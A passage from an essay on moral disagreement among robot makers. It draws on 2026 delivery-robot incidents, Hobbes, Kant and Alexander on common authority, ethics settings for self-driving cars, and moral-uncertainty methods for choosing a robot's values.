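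Finding out whom to complain to can be hard. Councillors in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline that delivery robots appeared there without warning and that they did not know at first which company had supplied the robots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the few known problems with such robots came to light only through lawsuits and reports that residents collected themselves. In Chicago, a resident's petition against the robots included an incident form that received more than 1,000 entries. The city later gave people an official place to complain by adding a delivery robot category to its 311 service line in December 2025, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).

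Of the five mechanisms, this one depends most directly on moral divergence, since robots that behaved alike wouldn't create this kind of inequality. But a society can treat people unfairly and still be orderly. Some of the variation might not even be unfair. If one family chooses a strict care home and another a relaxed one, their parents will get different treatment, but nobody has much to complain about. People have a stronger complaint when they didn't choose the difference and can't challenge it.

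### The older argument for a common judge

Long before robots existed, political philosophers asked what happens when everyone acts on their own moral judgement. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that one of the diseases that weaken a commonwealth is the doctrine "that every private man is judge of good and evil actions". He thought that people call things good or evil according to what they desire or hate, and that nature provides no common rule. When two people disagree, each assumes their own reasoning is right. Unless they agree to accept the verdict of an arbitrator or judge, they will either come to blows or never settle the matter. Hobbes concluded that the civil law must be the measure of good and evil actions, though he allowed private judgement in cases the law has not determined.

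Much of Hobbes's case does not apply to robots. People in his state of nature also fight because they compete for the same things, fear each other and want glory, but a delivery robot need not fear anyone or want glory.

Kant's version in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) applies better to robots because it does not assume that anyone is wicked. He argued that even well-disposed, law-abiding people can never be secure against violence from one another until they live under public law. Until then, each person has a right to do what seems right and good to them, whatever others think, and no judge has the authority to settle their disputes about rights. He concluded that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to accept a common authority. Companies whose robots share a pavement are in a similar position. Both companies in the walkway example had good intentions and a fair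 rule, but their robots still got stuck.

Kant also saw something wrong with imposing one's private judgement on others, even when the judgement is good. The woman with the lecturing robot could make the same complaint. Its maker may be right about blood pressure, but nobody gave the company the authority to decide how hard the robot should press her.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander makes a more practical case, based on the benefits of authoritative settlement. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, looks back on articles he wrote with the late Frederick Schauer. They argued that law exists because people disagree about morality and are unsure about it. By settling what people are to do, law reduces mistakes, conflict, failures of coordination, and the time and effort that go into deciding. People should therefore usually follow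 a settlement even when they think it is mistaken. A law that only required people to "do the right thing" would settle nothing, because they would still disagree about what that was.

The argument does not depend on deep disagreement. *Settling Moral Controversy* (Alexander and Sherwin, 2012) describes a community that already agrees on general moral values and tries to live by them. Its members still fall into controversies, so they give certain people the authority to settle them. Robinson, citing an earlier paper by Alexander, also observes that serious disagreement can arise among people who have similar moral views and are strongly motivated to be moral. Two teams of engineers can disagree in this way even if both want to respect a competent adult's choices.

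Alexander recognises that settlement has a drawback, because any rule precise enough to be useful will sometimes require the wrong thing. An authority can then be right to demand obedience while someone else is right to disobey, which Alexander calls "the gap". One of Alexander's examples is Abraham Lincoln, who rejected the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. A robot maker could face the same conflict. If a city ruled that the first robot to arrive always goes first, a company might have a good moral reason to let its robot push past a queue to deliver an urgently needed inhaler. The city would still have a good moral reason to fine the company, because companies that trusted their own judgement in such cases would often be wrong.

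This tradition supports a common authority over robots, but robot makers are not in a state of nature. They already live under courts and city councils that can settle disputes about who goes first. The argument also does not imply that every robot should follow the same moral theory. Alexander and Schauer thought that law could do its job only by leaving out most of morality, which they considered far too large for a legal system to absorb.

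### What happened on the streets in 2026

By 2026 there were enough delivery robots on American pavements to check some of these predictions, and robots did block each other. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports that Camron Bridgford, who had worked on an early trial of delivery robots, was eating outside a restaurant in Miami when two of them met and neither could get past. Eventually one backed out and the other went through. The article does not identify the makers or explain the cause.

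Other standoffs involved two machines from the same company. The Los Angeles Times column *Am I the only one who hates delivery robots?* (2026) describes two Coco robots that faced each other for minutes outside a café, forcing several people into the street. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes a similar encounter in Hollywood between two robots, apparently both from Serve Robotics, beside paramedics who were treating a man in distress. One robot backed out after half a minute, but the other stayed less than a foot from the scene until the man left on a stretcher. Self-driving cars have the same problem. A video in Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* shows two Waymo cars stopped at a junction until one turns right.

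Machines from one company presumably run much the same software with the same priorities, so moral differences between makers cannot explain these standoffs. More likely, both machines yielded. 360.ru's *Роботы-доставщики заблокировали друг другу путь на узкой дорожке*, a Russian report about two robots stuck on a narrow path, suggests that each recognised the other as an obstacle and stopped to avoid a collision. The walkway game predicts this failure for any pair of robots with no way to decide which goes first, even if their makers agree about everything.

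The Chicago collisions had physical causes and, in one case, a human one, but neither had anything to do with rival moral theories. On 22 March a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot smashed another. According to GRASP Lab, Serve's chief executive told reporters that three sensors had failed at once. Coco blamed poor light, which made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator who had decided to steer the robot through the shelter. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that dirt and snow make glass easier for robots to detect, and that rain can wash it clear again.

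In late August a group of Coco robots clogged another Chicago pavement because they all did the same thing. The company told ABC7 San Francisco that an error had caused several robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

Some of the residents' complaints have a moral side. The man who started the Chicago petition had liked the robots until one made his family get out of its way on what he called "the one strip reserved for walking". His petition had about 4,400 signatures when he spoke to MyJoyOnline, and he had heard reports of injuries and of robots blocking emergency vehicles. His objection is about whether robots or people should have priority on a pavement, and it would be the same if one company had made every robot in the city. The lawsuits in CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery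 companies Coco and Serve* also concern a moral choice, but they accuse both companies of illegally collecting people's biometric information, so they are not evidence that the companies' robots follow different values either.

Glendale's troubles began when delivery robots suddenly arrived. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor who later became mayor, said that he had seen a standoff between a robot and an elderly person, and that broken-down robots had blocked the pavement. He also objected that nobody had asked the city's permission. His colleague Ara Najarian saw no problem with robots that stopped for pedestrians and moved slowly. Butcher reports in *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* that the council voted 3–2 on 31 March to bring back a proposal for a moratorium. By September, Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, it had instead approved a one-year trial with two operators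 and up to 30 robots each. The disagreement about morality and policy in Glendale was among the councillors, who settled it by voting.

In the Next City article, David Rodriguez, a co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, says robots should stay off any pavement too narrow for them to pass someone in a wheelchair, because using it would be disrespectful. This remark is the clearest sign of a moral difference between makers. A company that disagreed would send its robots down more streets and inconvenience more wheelchair users. But Rodriguez declined to give a minimum width, so nobody outside the company can tell how Robot.com's rule differs from a competitor's.

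The causes that companies or reporters identified were faults in navigation and sensing, a deployment error and an operator's bad decision, not moral differences between makers. The evidence is thin, because much of it comes from viral videos and the companies themselves, and nobody has systematically compared encounters between different makes. It also covers only delivery robots, which make few of the moral choices that a care robot makes. Serve says that more than 99% of its deliveries go smoothly, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. At that rate, up to about 170 of its first 17,000 deliveries in Glendale could have had problems, and the company does not say what those problems were.

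### People disagree too

People have never agreed about morality, yet cities function. One bus passenger might report a colleague for breaking a safety rule and another never would, but both get to work without incident. This is possible because living together requires fairly few common rules and leaves everything else to private judgement. So robots with conflicting moral values may be able to share a city too. Wallach and Allen likewise saw no reason why all machines must share one code.

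Variety also has benefits. A woman who hates her lecturing robot can ask for one like the robot in the lounge, and without meeting that robot she might not have known she had reason to complain. A religious family and a secular one may want different things from a companion for their grandmother. If every company had to build the same morals into its robots, somebody would have to choose those morals, and everyone who disagreed would have to live with them.

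The objection is strongest when the shared code might be mistaken. Suppose ten companies have equal shares of the market, and each has a 10% chance of building a serious moral mistake into its robots. If they all use one code, there is a 10% chance that every robot is faulty. If they work independently, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one company makes a mistake rises to 65%. The expected number of faulty robots is the same in both cases, but with separate codes people can compare the robots, notice the faulty ones and replace them. Alexander accepts a version of this point, since a bad enough settlement can be worse than none.

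The calculation assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently, but they may not, and variety doesn't protect people against mistakes that the companies share. Two rival companies' robots drove into glass bus shelters within three days, because glass is hard for every company's sensors to detect. Companies can also share moral mistakes, such as the neglect of privacy that Han and colleagues found.

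### How robots differ from people

Defenders of the disorder argument can reply that people's disagreements do little damage for reasons that do not apply to machines. One reason is that people are not copies of each other. Suppose a city has 10,000 human carers, each with a 1% chance on any given day of wrongly telling a relative about a private matter. About 100 will do so each day, rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose the carers are 10,000 copies of one robot, and all of them make this mistake when the same trigger occurs, such as a faulty update, on one day in a hundred. The average is still 100 disclosures a day, but most days have none and the day of the trigger has 10,000, which is much harder for families and managers to cope with.

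Copying the same rules to every robot in a fleet also makes clashes between two fleets recur. Two people who block each other in the covered walkway will probably handle it better next time, but if robots of types A and B meet there 500 times a day, their rules will clash about 250 times a day until somebody changes the software.

This reply shows that robots differ from people, but not that they should all have the same morals. A single code for every company would make all robots near copies of each other and make the bad day worse. Copying also has an advantage, because a company can correct thousands of robots at once. After the crash in Chicago, Serve updated its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. A city that wanted human couriers to slow down would have to persuade them one at a time.

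Robots also lack shame. A man who blocks a pavement usually notices people's expressions and moves, even if he thinks he has every right to stand there. A robot feels no such discomfort, though its maker can build a substitute for it. A few weeks after the crash, Serve put an advertisement on the repaired shelter, written in the robot's voice, apologising for the "dramatic entrance". The company had a reputation to protect, and that concern can partly substitute for shame, but it works slowly and only when people know which company to blame.

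People also negotiate easily. Two people at opposite ends of the walkway can settle the matter with a wave, and the one carrying noodles, even if he got there first, will probably let the one carrying medicine through. Robots could in principle do this faster than people. *Designed to Cooperate* notes that car makers already have emerging standards for messages between vehicles, but that cooperation between machines in physical space is only beginning. Robots from rival companies that have no common language cannot bargain, so each must fall back on its own rule. This seems to be the best of the replies, because it explains why a minor disagreement that people would resolve in a second could leave two robots stuck. Making robots better at communicating might solve the problem without changing anyone's moral views.

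The last difference is upbringing. People who grow up in the same town learn early when to queue and when to let someone through. A delivery robot may come from a company in another country whose engineers have never visited the town where it works. But people who move to a new city manage without having grown up there, and the AI models that increasingly control robots have a kind of shared upbringing, since they learn from much of the same human writing. Robots from different makers may therefore have more in common than two strangers do, though what they share may not suit the town where they work.

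## Who should choose the values

Suppose the woman in the flats has a reminder robot that her daughter bought. The company that designed the robot, the daughter who owns it and the woman who lives with it could each claim the right to decide whether it reports a missed dose. If people could agree which of them should choose, the designers' moral disagreements would matter less, because designers would often have to build in somebody else's answer.

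### The designer

Designers know the most about their machine, including how often its sensors fail and what it will do if the woman mutters instead of answering. They can also consult specialists. According to Raconteur, Amazon works with national crisis counsellors on what its assistant Alexa should say to people who mention depression, abuse or assault. Few owners could do as well by choosing from a menu.

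Designers may also be liable for the results. In *The Ethical Knob*, a legal analysis of self-driving cars, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) compare a programmer with a human driver. A driver who hits several pedestrians because swerving would have killed him can plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would justify programming a car to kill many people to save one. It seems unfair to hold a company liable for a choice that somebody else makes.

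Lawmakers decide who is liable for what a robot does. Formosa and Ryan note that regulation could place full legal responsibility for a self-driving car on either its manufacturer or its owner, much as dog owners are responsible for animals they do not fully control. Liability also gives a company a reason to protect itself, which may not lead it to treat people well. A robot that reports every missed dose is probably easier to defend in court than one that does not, whatever the patient wants.

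Knowing how to build a robot also does not entitle anyone to decide how it should treat strangers. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Robinson quotes, wants to avoid a situation in which "some people simply impose their values on others". He asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. A company that builds in the moral theory it believes is imposing its values, even if the theory is true. Robinson says it is hard to find anyone who recommends this approach, but a company that consults nobody takes it by default.

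The company could hire moral experts, if such people exist. Professional ethicists know more of the arguments than most of us and have more practice at spotting bad ones. But nobody has a test for ethicists comparable to judging a doctor partly by whether patients recover. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found, discouragingly, that the order of questions sways philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's.

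Even real experts might lack the authority to decide. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović imagines an ethics committee that can freeze time just before a crash and deliberate for as long as it likes about whom the car should hit. He argues that the committee would still be using the victim for other people's benefit without their consent.

### The owner

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar describes a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks there is no right answer that a designer could apply to every such case. He compares the passenger to a dying patient, who has the right to decide whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. He argues that a carmaker that decides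 for its passengers is being paternalistic, because it takes a deeply personal decision away from them. A very old passenger, for example, might always choose to save the child.

Doctors seek consent only for decisions serious enough to warrant it, and Millar wants designers to apply a similar test when deciding what a car should ask about. In *Proxy Prudence*, he extends the idea to other robots, arguing that in some contexts a robot acts as a moral proxy, carrying out a decision on a person's behalf.

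The medical comparison fails because a patient who refuses resuscitation risks only his own life, while the passenger also decides whether a child lives. The child has at least as much at stake but no access to the controls. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

Letting owners choose would also make robots less consistent. The disagreement would be among millions of customers instead of a few dozen companies, and a pedestrian would not know which values an approaching car followed.

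### A knob for the car's ethics

Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" with three modes that would let owners or passengers make this choice. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people. In impartial mode, it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passenger. The table shows who dies in two kinds of crash.

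| Setting | One pedestrian or the passenger | Several pedestrians or the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Passenger | Passenger |
| Impartial | Either, by a default rule or at random | Passenger |
| Egoistic | Pedestrian | Pedestrians |

The knob proposed by Contissa and colleagues lets people choose how much their car favours its passenger over others, but not which moral theory it follows. The setting has no effect when the passenger is not in danger. If the car must then hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues would have it minimise deaths, even if its owner thinks it is wrong to steer into the passer-by.

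Outcomes in real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger chooses a number *w* between 0 and 1 for the importance of their own life, and the other person's life gets the rest, 1 − *w*. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*, the car swerves when

*w* × *p* < (1 − *w*) × *q*

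Suppose *w* is 0.6, so the passenger values their own life one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car picks the option with the lower score, so it swerves. If *q* were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. With *q* back at 0.9, the car stops swerving once *w* passes about 0.64, so a slight turn of the knob could change which of them the car endangers.

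At *w* = 0.95, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian if that spared its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and say that each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to allow. People could therefore choose their settings only within limits set by others. A manufacturer whose knob permitted illegal settings would be liable along with the passenger, and people who chose selfish settings would probably pay more for insurance.

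Hackers might also change a robot's values. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, mentions a Jeep that hackers controlled remotely while it was on the road. Anyone who could do that to a self-driving car could probably change its ethics setting too.

### Cars people admire but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that asked people in the United States which settings for self-driving cars they approved of and which they would buy. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many lives the sacrifice would save, and in the second survey only 23% approved of it when it would save a single pedestrian.

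People were much less keen to buy such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to buy different cars. The median was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others. In the fourth, they divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

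A government could require every self-driving car to minimise deaths, but fewer people might buy one. In the last survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. They concluded that regulation may be necessary but could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

Some invented figures show how easily this could happen. Suppose a city would have 100 road deaths a year if people did all the driving, 10 if every car drove itself and protected its passengers, and 9 if every car drove itself and minimised total deaths. If 60% of drivers switch to protective cars, and deaths fall in proportion, the city has 40 + 6 = 46 deaths a year. Making the death-minimising setting compulsory would lead to more than 46 deaths if it put off even one in fifty of those buyers, because ordinary driving is so much more dangerous than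 either kind of self-driving car. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses game theory to analyse the same trade-off between reducing harm in a crash and persuading people to adopt the cars.

The survey answers are a weak guide to what people would do. The participants were judging a product they could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that public feeling might change. Many self-driving cars, including Waymo's, are now taxis. Their passengers do not buy the car, and the company that owns it has reasons to care about pedestrians as well as passengers.

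### The case for one compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a compulsory setting for autonomous cars is in everyone's interest, even though few people would choose it for themselves. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example, in which three people travel in two cars. The expected number of deaths in a dilemma is 1 if the cars minimise deaths and 1.5 if they protect their own passengers first.

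These figures follow if one person rides alone, the other two ride together, and the people in one of the cars must die. Cars that minimise deaths sacrifice the lone traveller. If both cars are selfish and chance decides which one survives, one or two people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone equally likely to be in any of the three seats has a one-in-three chance of dying if all cars must minimise deaths and a one-in-two chance if both cars are selfish.

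Letting people choose their cars' settings would not lead to the safer result, because selfishness is self-defeating here, as it is among Parfit's parents. Bracanović explains that Gogoll and Müller expect even considerate people to choose selfish settings once they realise that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require all cars to minimise harm to everyone affected. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* adds that if owners could make their cars respond to personal features, they would probably favour people like themselves or their own families.

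However, the compulsory setting is in everyone's interest only if everyone has a similar chance of being in each seat. In the example, a man who always drives to work alone would certainly die under the compulsory setting, but would have an even chance of surviving with selfish cars. The rule would protect a family that fills its car by putting him in more danger. He might still think the rule fair, but Gogoll and Müller could not persuade him by appealing to his own safety.

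They also assume that most people would choose selfishly, but that may depend on the country. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). Most British respondents wanted a car that would save the most lives or protect their family, while Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory setting than one that let them choose. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that offering some choice may be best, since the number of people who switch to driverless cars probably affects road deaths more than the setting does. The samples were small and unrepresentative, but the results are a reason to doubt that most people everywhere would choose selfishly.

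A defender of the compulsory setting could reply that people would accept it if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. Robinson points out that people can disagree about what they would choose without knowing this, and about how much that choice matters if most of them actually want cars that favour their passengers.

Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings. He accepts that a compulsory setting would save the most lives, but compares it to a lottery in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person and use the organs to save several patients. Most people would find such a lottery terrifying, even if it improved everyone's chances of survival. He also quotes the German ethics commission's objection that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner". He would build cars with no rules for choosing one life over another.

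The comparison with the lottery is only partly convincing. The healthy person was safe until the doctors arrived, whereas in many crashes everyone the car might hit is already in danger. Someone also has to choose how a car without an ethics setting behaves. If it always brakes and stays in its lane, that rule will determine who dies in some crashes. The rule may be good, because it is predictable and ignores personal features, but Bracanović would still need to say who has the authority to choose it.

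### The people affected

The child in front of the tunnel did not design or buy the car, and the woman in the flats did not choose her robot, though she has to live with what it does. People who bear the results of a decision seem to have a claim to take part in it, and the claim is especially strong when they cannot walk away. Owners can have this claim too. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that a person's autonomy includes the chance to influence public decisions about transport, as well as control over their own car.

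One difficulty is that nobody knows in advance whom a car will endanger, so its settings affect more or less the whole public. Another is that some people have more at stake than others. A neighbour who overhears the reminder robot is affected, but should hardly have as much say as the woman it lectures. Robinson gives everyone equal weight for simplicity, and leaves open who should count and by how much.

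Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong, so a referendum on crash settings would not settle what is right. This is true, but Gabriel was looking for a fair way to decide, and a fair decision can be mistaken. The objection is more useful as a warning that a vote needs limits, since a majority could otherwise vote to put a minority at risk. There are also many ways to combine votes, and they can give different results.

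The same people can also give conflicting answers. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants thought self-sacrificing cars were moral, but on average participants opposed enforcing the sacrifice by law. A designer who followed the public's moral judgment would build self-sacrificing cars, while one who followed its views on regulation would leave the choice open.

### Four versions of a runaway train

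In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge a robot differently when they think about its designers. They asked 1,002 US adults about a mine train that has lost its brakes with four miners on board. If nobody acts, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Diverting it onto a side rail will save them but kill another miner.

Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman could divert the train, and in the second, an advanced repair robot could. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth described the same programmed robot, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they should do so.

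| Who participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants held the robot and the repairman to much the same standard. The share who thought diverting the train was permissible fell by eight or nine percentage points when the engineers were mentioned. The evidence is borderline for the engineers themselves, because a gap as large as the one between them and the unexplained robot would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The 13-point gap in whether they *should* divert the train is much less likely to be due to chance.

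A designer who wants to follow public opinion has to decide which opinion to follow. People have views about what a person should do in the robot's place, what a robot should do, and what engineers should program a robot to do. Chen and Xie found that these views can differ, and they regard the choice among them as a moral decision, not a technical one.

There is a good case for giving priority to the judgement about engineers, because it addresses the question that designers face. Every robot has designers, so people who judge a robot without thinking about them overlook part of the situation. But the same miners' lives are at stake in all four versions. Some participants may just have become suspicious when they read about a company, and that would be a poor reason to let four people die instead of one.

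Chen and Xie suggest two possible reasons why mentioning the engineers made a difference. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written comments offer some support for the second explanation. The objection that robots lack moral agency was a main or secondary theme in 12.4% of comments about the programmed robot, compared with 7.6% when the story did not mention programmers. Engineers could not satisfy people who object to a machine making the decision by programming the robot to leave the train alone, because that would also be a decision about who dies.

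In this experiment, a designer who followed the majority would divert the train whichever question the public answered. The choice of question matters more when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people thought it permissible for a robot to do something, and mentioning its engineers reduced that by nine points, only 46% would still think so. The word "permissible" matters too, since 89 participants said diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway.

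These results come from one dilemma and one country. Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written rules or trained the robot on data. People may judge designers more strictly for a rule they wrote than for behaviour a model learned, so the results may not apply to robots that run on trained models.

### From cars to homes and workplaces

Much of the debate about cars depends on the passenger's life being at stake. The owner of a vehicle without a passenger has much less to lose. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), the company Nuro says that a vehicle with nobody inside can put people's safety ahead of its contents. Few customers would reject a delivery company because its robot might ruin their order to avoid hitting a child, so Bonnefon and colleagues' worry about frightening buyers away hardly applies to pavement robots.

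Gogoll and Müller's argument carries over only when one owner's settings affect other owners. Delivery robots that always push ahead can leave everyone waiting longer, so there is a case for a common rule about who goes first. But whether the woman's robot tells her daughter about a missed tablet makes almost no difference to anyone else's robot, so requiring every household to use the same privacy setting would restrict people without solving a shared problem.

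Millar's argument is stronger for a robot at home than for a car on the road, but it supports the woman, not her daughter. The medical comparison fits a refused tablet almost perfectly, because the choice mainly concerns the patient's own body. The daughter's claim rests on having paid for the robot, but paying for a patient's medicine does not entitle a relative to decide whether the patient takes it. If the woman had advanced dementia, her daughter might have a better claim, but it would rest on speaking for her mother, not on buying the robot.

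A car has to follow a setting chosen before the crash, because nobody has time to answer a question during one. A reminder robot usually has hours, so it can ask its user, "Do you want me to tell your daughter?" and ask again next month in case the user has changed her mind. Designers would still have to decide what the robot should do if the user was confused or did not answer, but they would impose their own view much less often.

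The owner of a household device should not make every choice about how it behaves. Raconteur discusses whether a voice assistant should call the police if it overhears domestic violence. If owners could switch this feature off, an attacker who owned the device could disable it. But if nobody could switch it off, the assistant might mistake a film for an assault and send police to the family watching it. The people at risk need a say in when the assistant calls the police, and they may be unable to speak freely in front of the person who bought it.

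In workplaces, too, the people who buy a robot are not the ones who have to work with it. A warehouse manager might admire a robot that keeps workers' mistakes confidential but buy one that records everything. This resembles the gap Bonnefon and colleagues found between the cars people praised and the cars they would buy, except that the workers are not customers. Workers could refuse to work near the robot, at the risk of losing their jobs, or bargain over its settings through a union.

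## Robots that weigh several moral views

Even if the woman in the flats, her daughter and her doctor all have a say in how her reminder robot behaves, they may disagree about whether it should report a missed dose. The designer could build in whichever view seems right, or build a robot that weighs several views each time it decides. Some writers hope the second approach would make the designer's own moral theory matter less.

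### Moral, compromise and epistemic solutions

Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution for designing a machine when people disagree about morality. Moral solutions apply a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignore who believes what. Compromise solutions use people's conflicting views in a procedure, such as a vote, that aims at a fair or acceptable outcome. Epistemic solutions treat people's views as evidence about what is right.

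The right kind of solution is less obvious for moral disagreements than for most others. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither of them is mistaken, so they need a compromise. If they disagree about whether a cinema is open, one of them is wrong, and what each believes is evidence of whether it is open. In Robinson's example of a moral disagreement, Emma thinks that she and Fred should give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Their preferences don't clash, because they both want the holiday equally, and only if it is morally permissible, but they can't look up the answer either.

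In the crudest moral solution, the designer picks a theory and imposes it. Better versions look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, or would accept if they did not know their own place in society. Robinson thinks this can reduce a disagreement but will rarely remove it.

She concludes that moral solutions are the weakest, and that neither of the other two kinds is better in general. Both can give everyone's opinion equal weight, but they make a robot a little less predictable than a single theory would, because its behaviour depends on the opinions of the people it affects. Robots that consulted the residents of each building could treat the same refusal differently in two buildings, even if one company had made them all.

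Robinson argues that the choice of approach should depend on moral risk, which is the chance of getting things wrong morally and how much is at stake. Every approach involves contentious decisions, or "morally risky design choices". A compromise system that guessed people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases might be riskier than an epistemic system that drew on moral philosophers' views about the right to healthcare. With better information, the compromise system might be safer. The test is sensible, but two companies could apply it honestly and disagree, because judging how bad a mistake would be depends on one's moral views.

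### A machine that is unsure about morality

In 2017, Bogosian proposed an epistemic solution, in which a machine is uncertain about morality and gives some weight to the judgements of several moral theories. The question of how to act on such doubts dates back at least to the sixteenth century, when Catholic theologians debated what to do if Church authorities disagreed about a moral matter.

The most popular rule today is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, define choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, and defend a form of this rule as the default. A machine that follows it multiplies each theory's score for an act by the probability that the theory is true, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. For an act *a* and theories 1 to *n*, the total is

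p₁ × score₁(a) + p₂ × score₂(a) + … + pₙ × scoreₙ(a)

The rule can favour caution. Suppose a machine advising Emma and Fred assigns a 50% probability to their having a duty to give the money away. It may tell them to donate, because keeping the money would be very wrong if the duty exists, while giving it away would be only slightly bad if it doesn't.

The reminder robot chooses in the same way between telling a relative, reminding the woman again and accepting her refusal. Suppose its designer considers two theories, a welfare theory that scores each option only by the harm it prevents and an autonomy theory that scores it only by how much it reduces her autonomy. If *p* is the probability that the welfare theory is true, the autonomy theory has probability 1 − *p*.

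| Option | Welfare score | Autonomy score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a relative | 6 | −5 | 6p − 5(1 − p) = 11p − 5 |
| Remind again | 2 | −1 | 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 |
| Accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling beats reminding when 11*p* − 5 is more than 3*p* − 1, that is, when *p* is above 1/2. Reminding beats accepting when *p* is above 1/3. The robot therefore accepts her refusal if *p* is below 1/3, reminds her if *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, and tells a relative if *p* is above 1/2.

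So designers with different probabilities still build different robots. This calculation is equivalent to the earlier medicine one, because dividing every total by *p* gives harm prevented minus *k* times the loss of autonomy, where *k* is (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the three designers who chose 0.5, 1.5 and 3 for *k* had instead chosen probabilities of 2/3, 2/5 and 1/4, their robots would have acted the same way.

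The method can still make robots behave more alike if it makes designers less certain. A company certain of the welfare theory would build a robot that tells, and one certain of the autonomy theory would build a robot that accepts. If both admitted some doubt and settled on probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, both robots would remind her. But two companies that started at 0.45 and moved to 0.55 and 0.3 after more reflection would end up further apart. The method removes inconsistency only if the companies use the same probabilities, scores and list of theories.

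### Where shared probabilities could come from

The probability assigned to each moral view could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Using designers' beliefs would reproduce their disagreements, so a survey looks more promising.

A designer could set *p* from a survey of philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured consequentialism and 32% favoured deontology. If the designer uses these figures for the welfare and autonomy theories and ignores the other respondents, *p* is 31/63, or about 0.49, and the robot reminds the woman. If the designer counts only respondents who endorsed a single theory, the figures are 21% for consequentialism and 20% for deontology, so *p* is about 0.51 and the robot calls her daughter. So two companies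 could use the same survey in good faith and build robots that act differently. Both would also leave out virtue ethics, the most popular of the three theories, because there is no obvious way to turn it into scores.

A regulator could also survey the public. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) describes a society as a few classes of people, each with its own moral preferences. The regulator could take the size of each class as the probability that its view is correct. However, the share of people who believe a theory is a poor measure of how likely it is to be true. Robinson compares this with physics, where a popular vote would produce an inaccurate "folk physics". The regulator might do better to admit that its numbers are a political settlement. The numbers would make robots more consistent whether or not they reflected how likely each view is to be correct.

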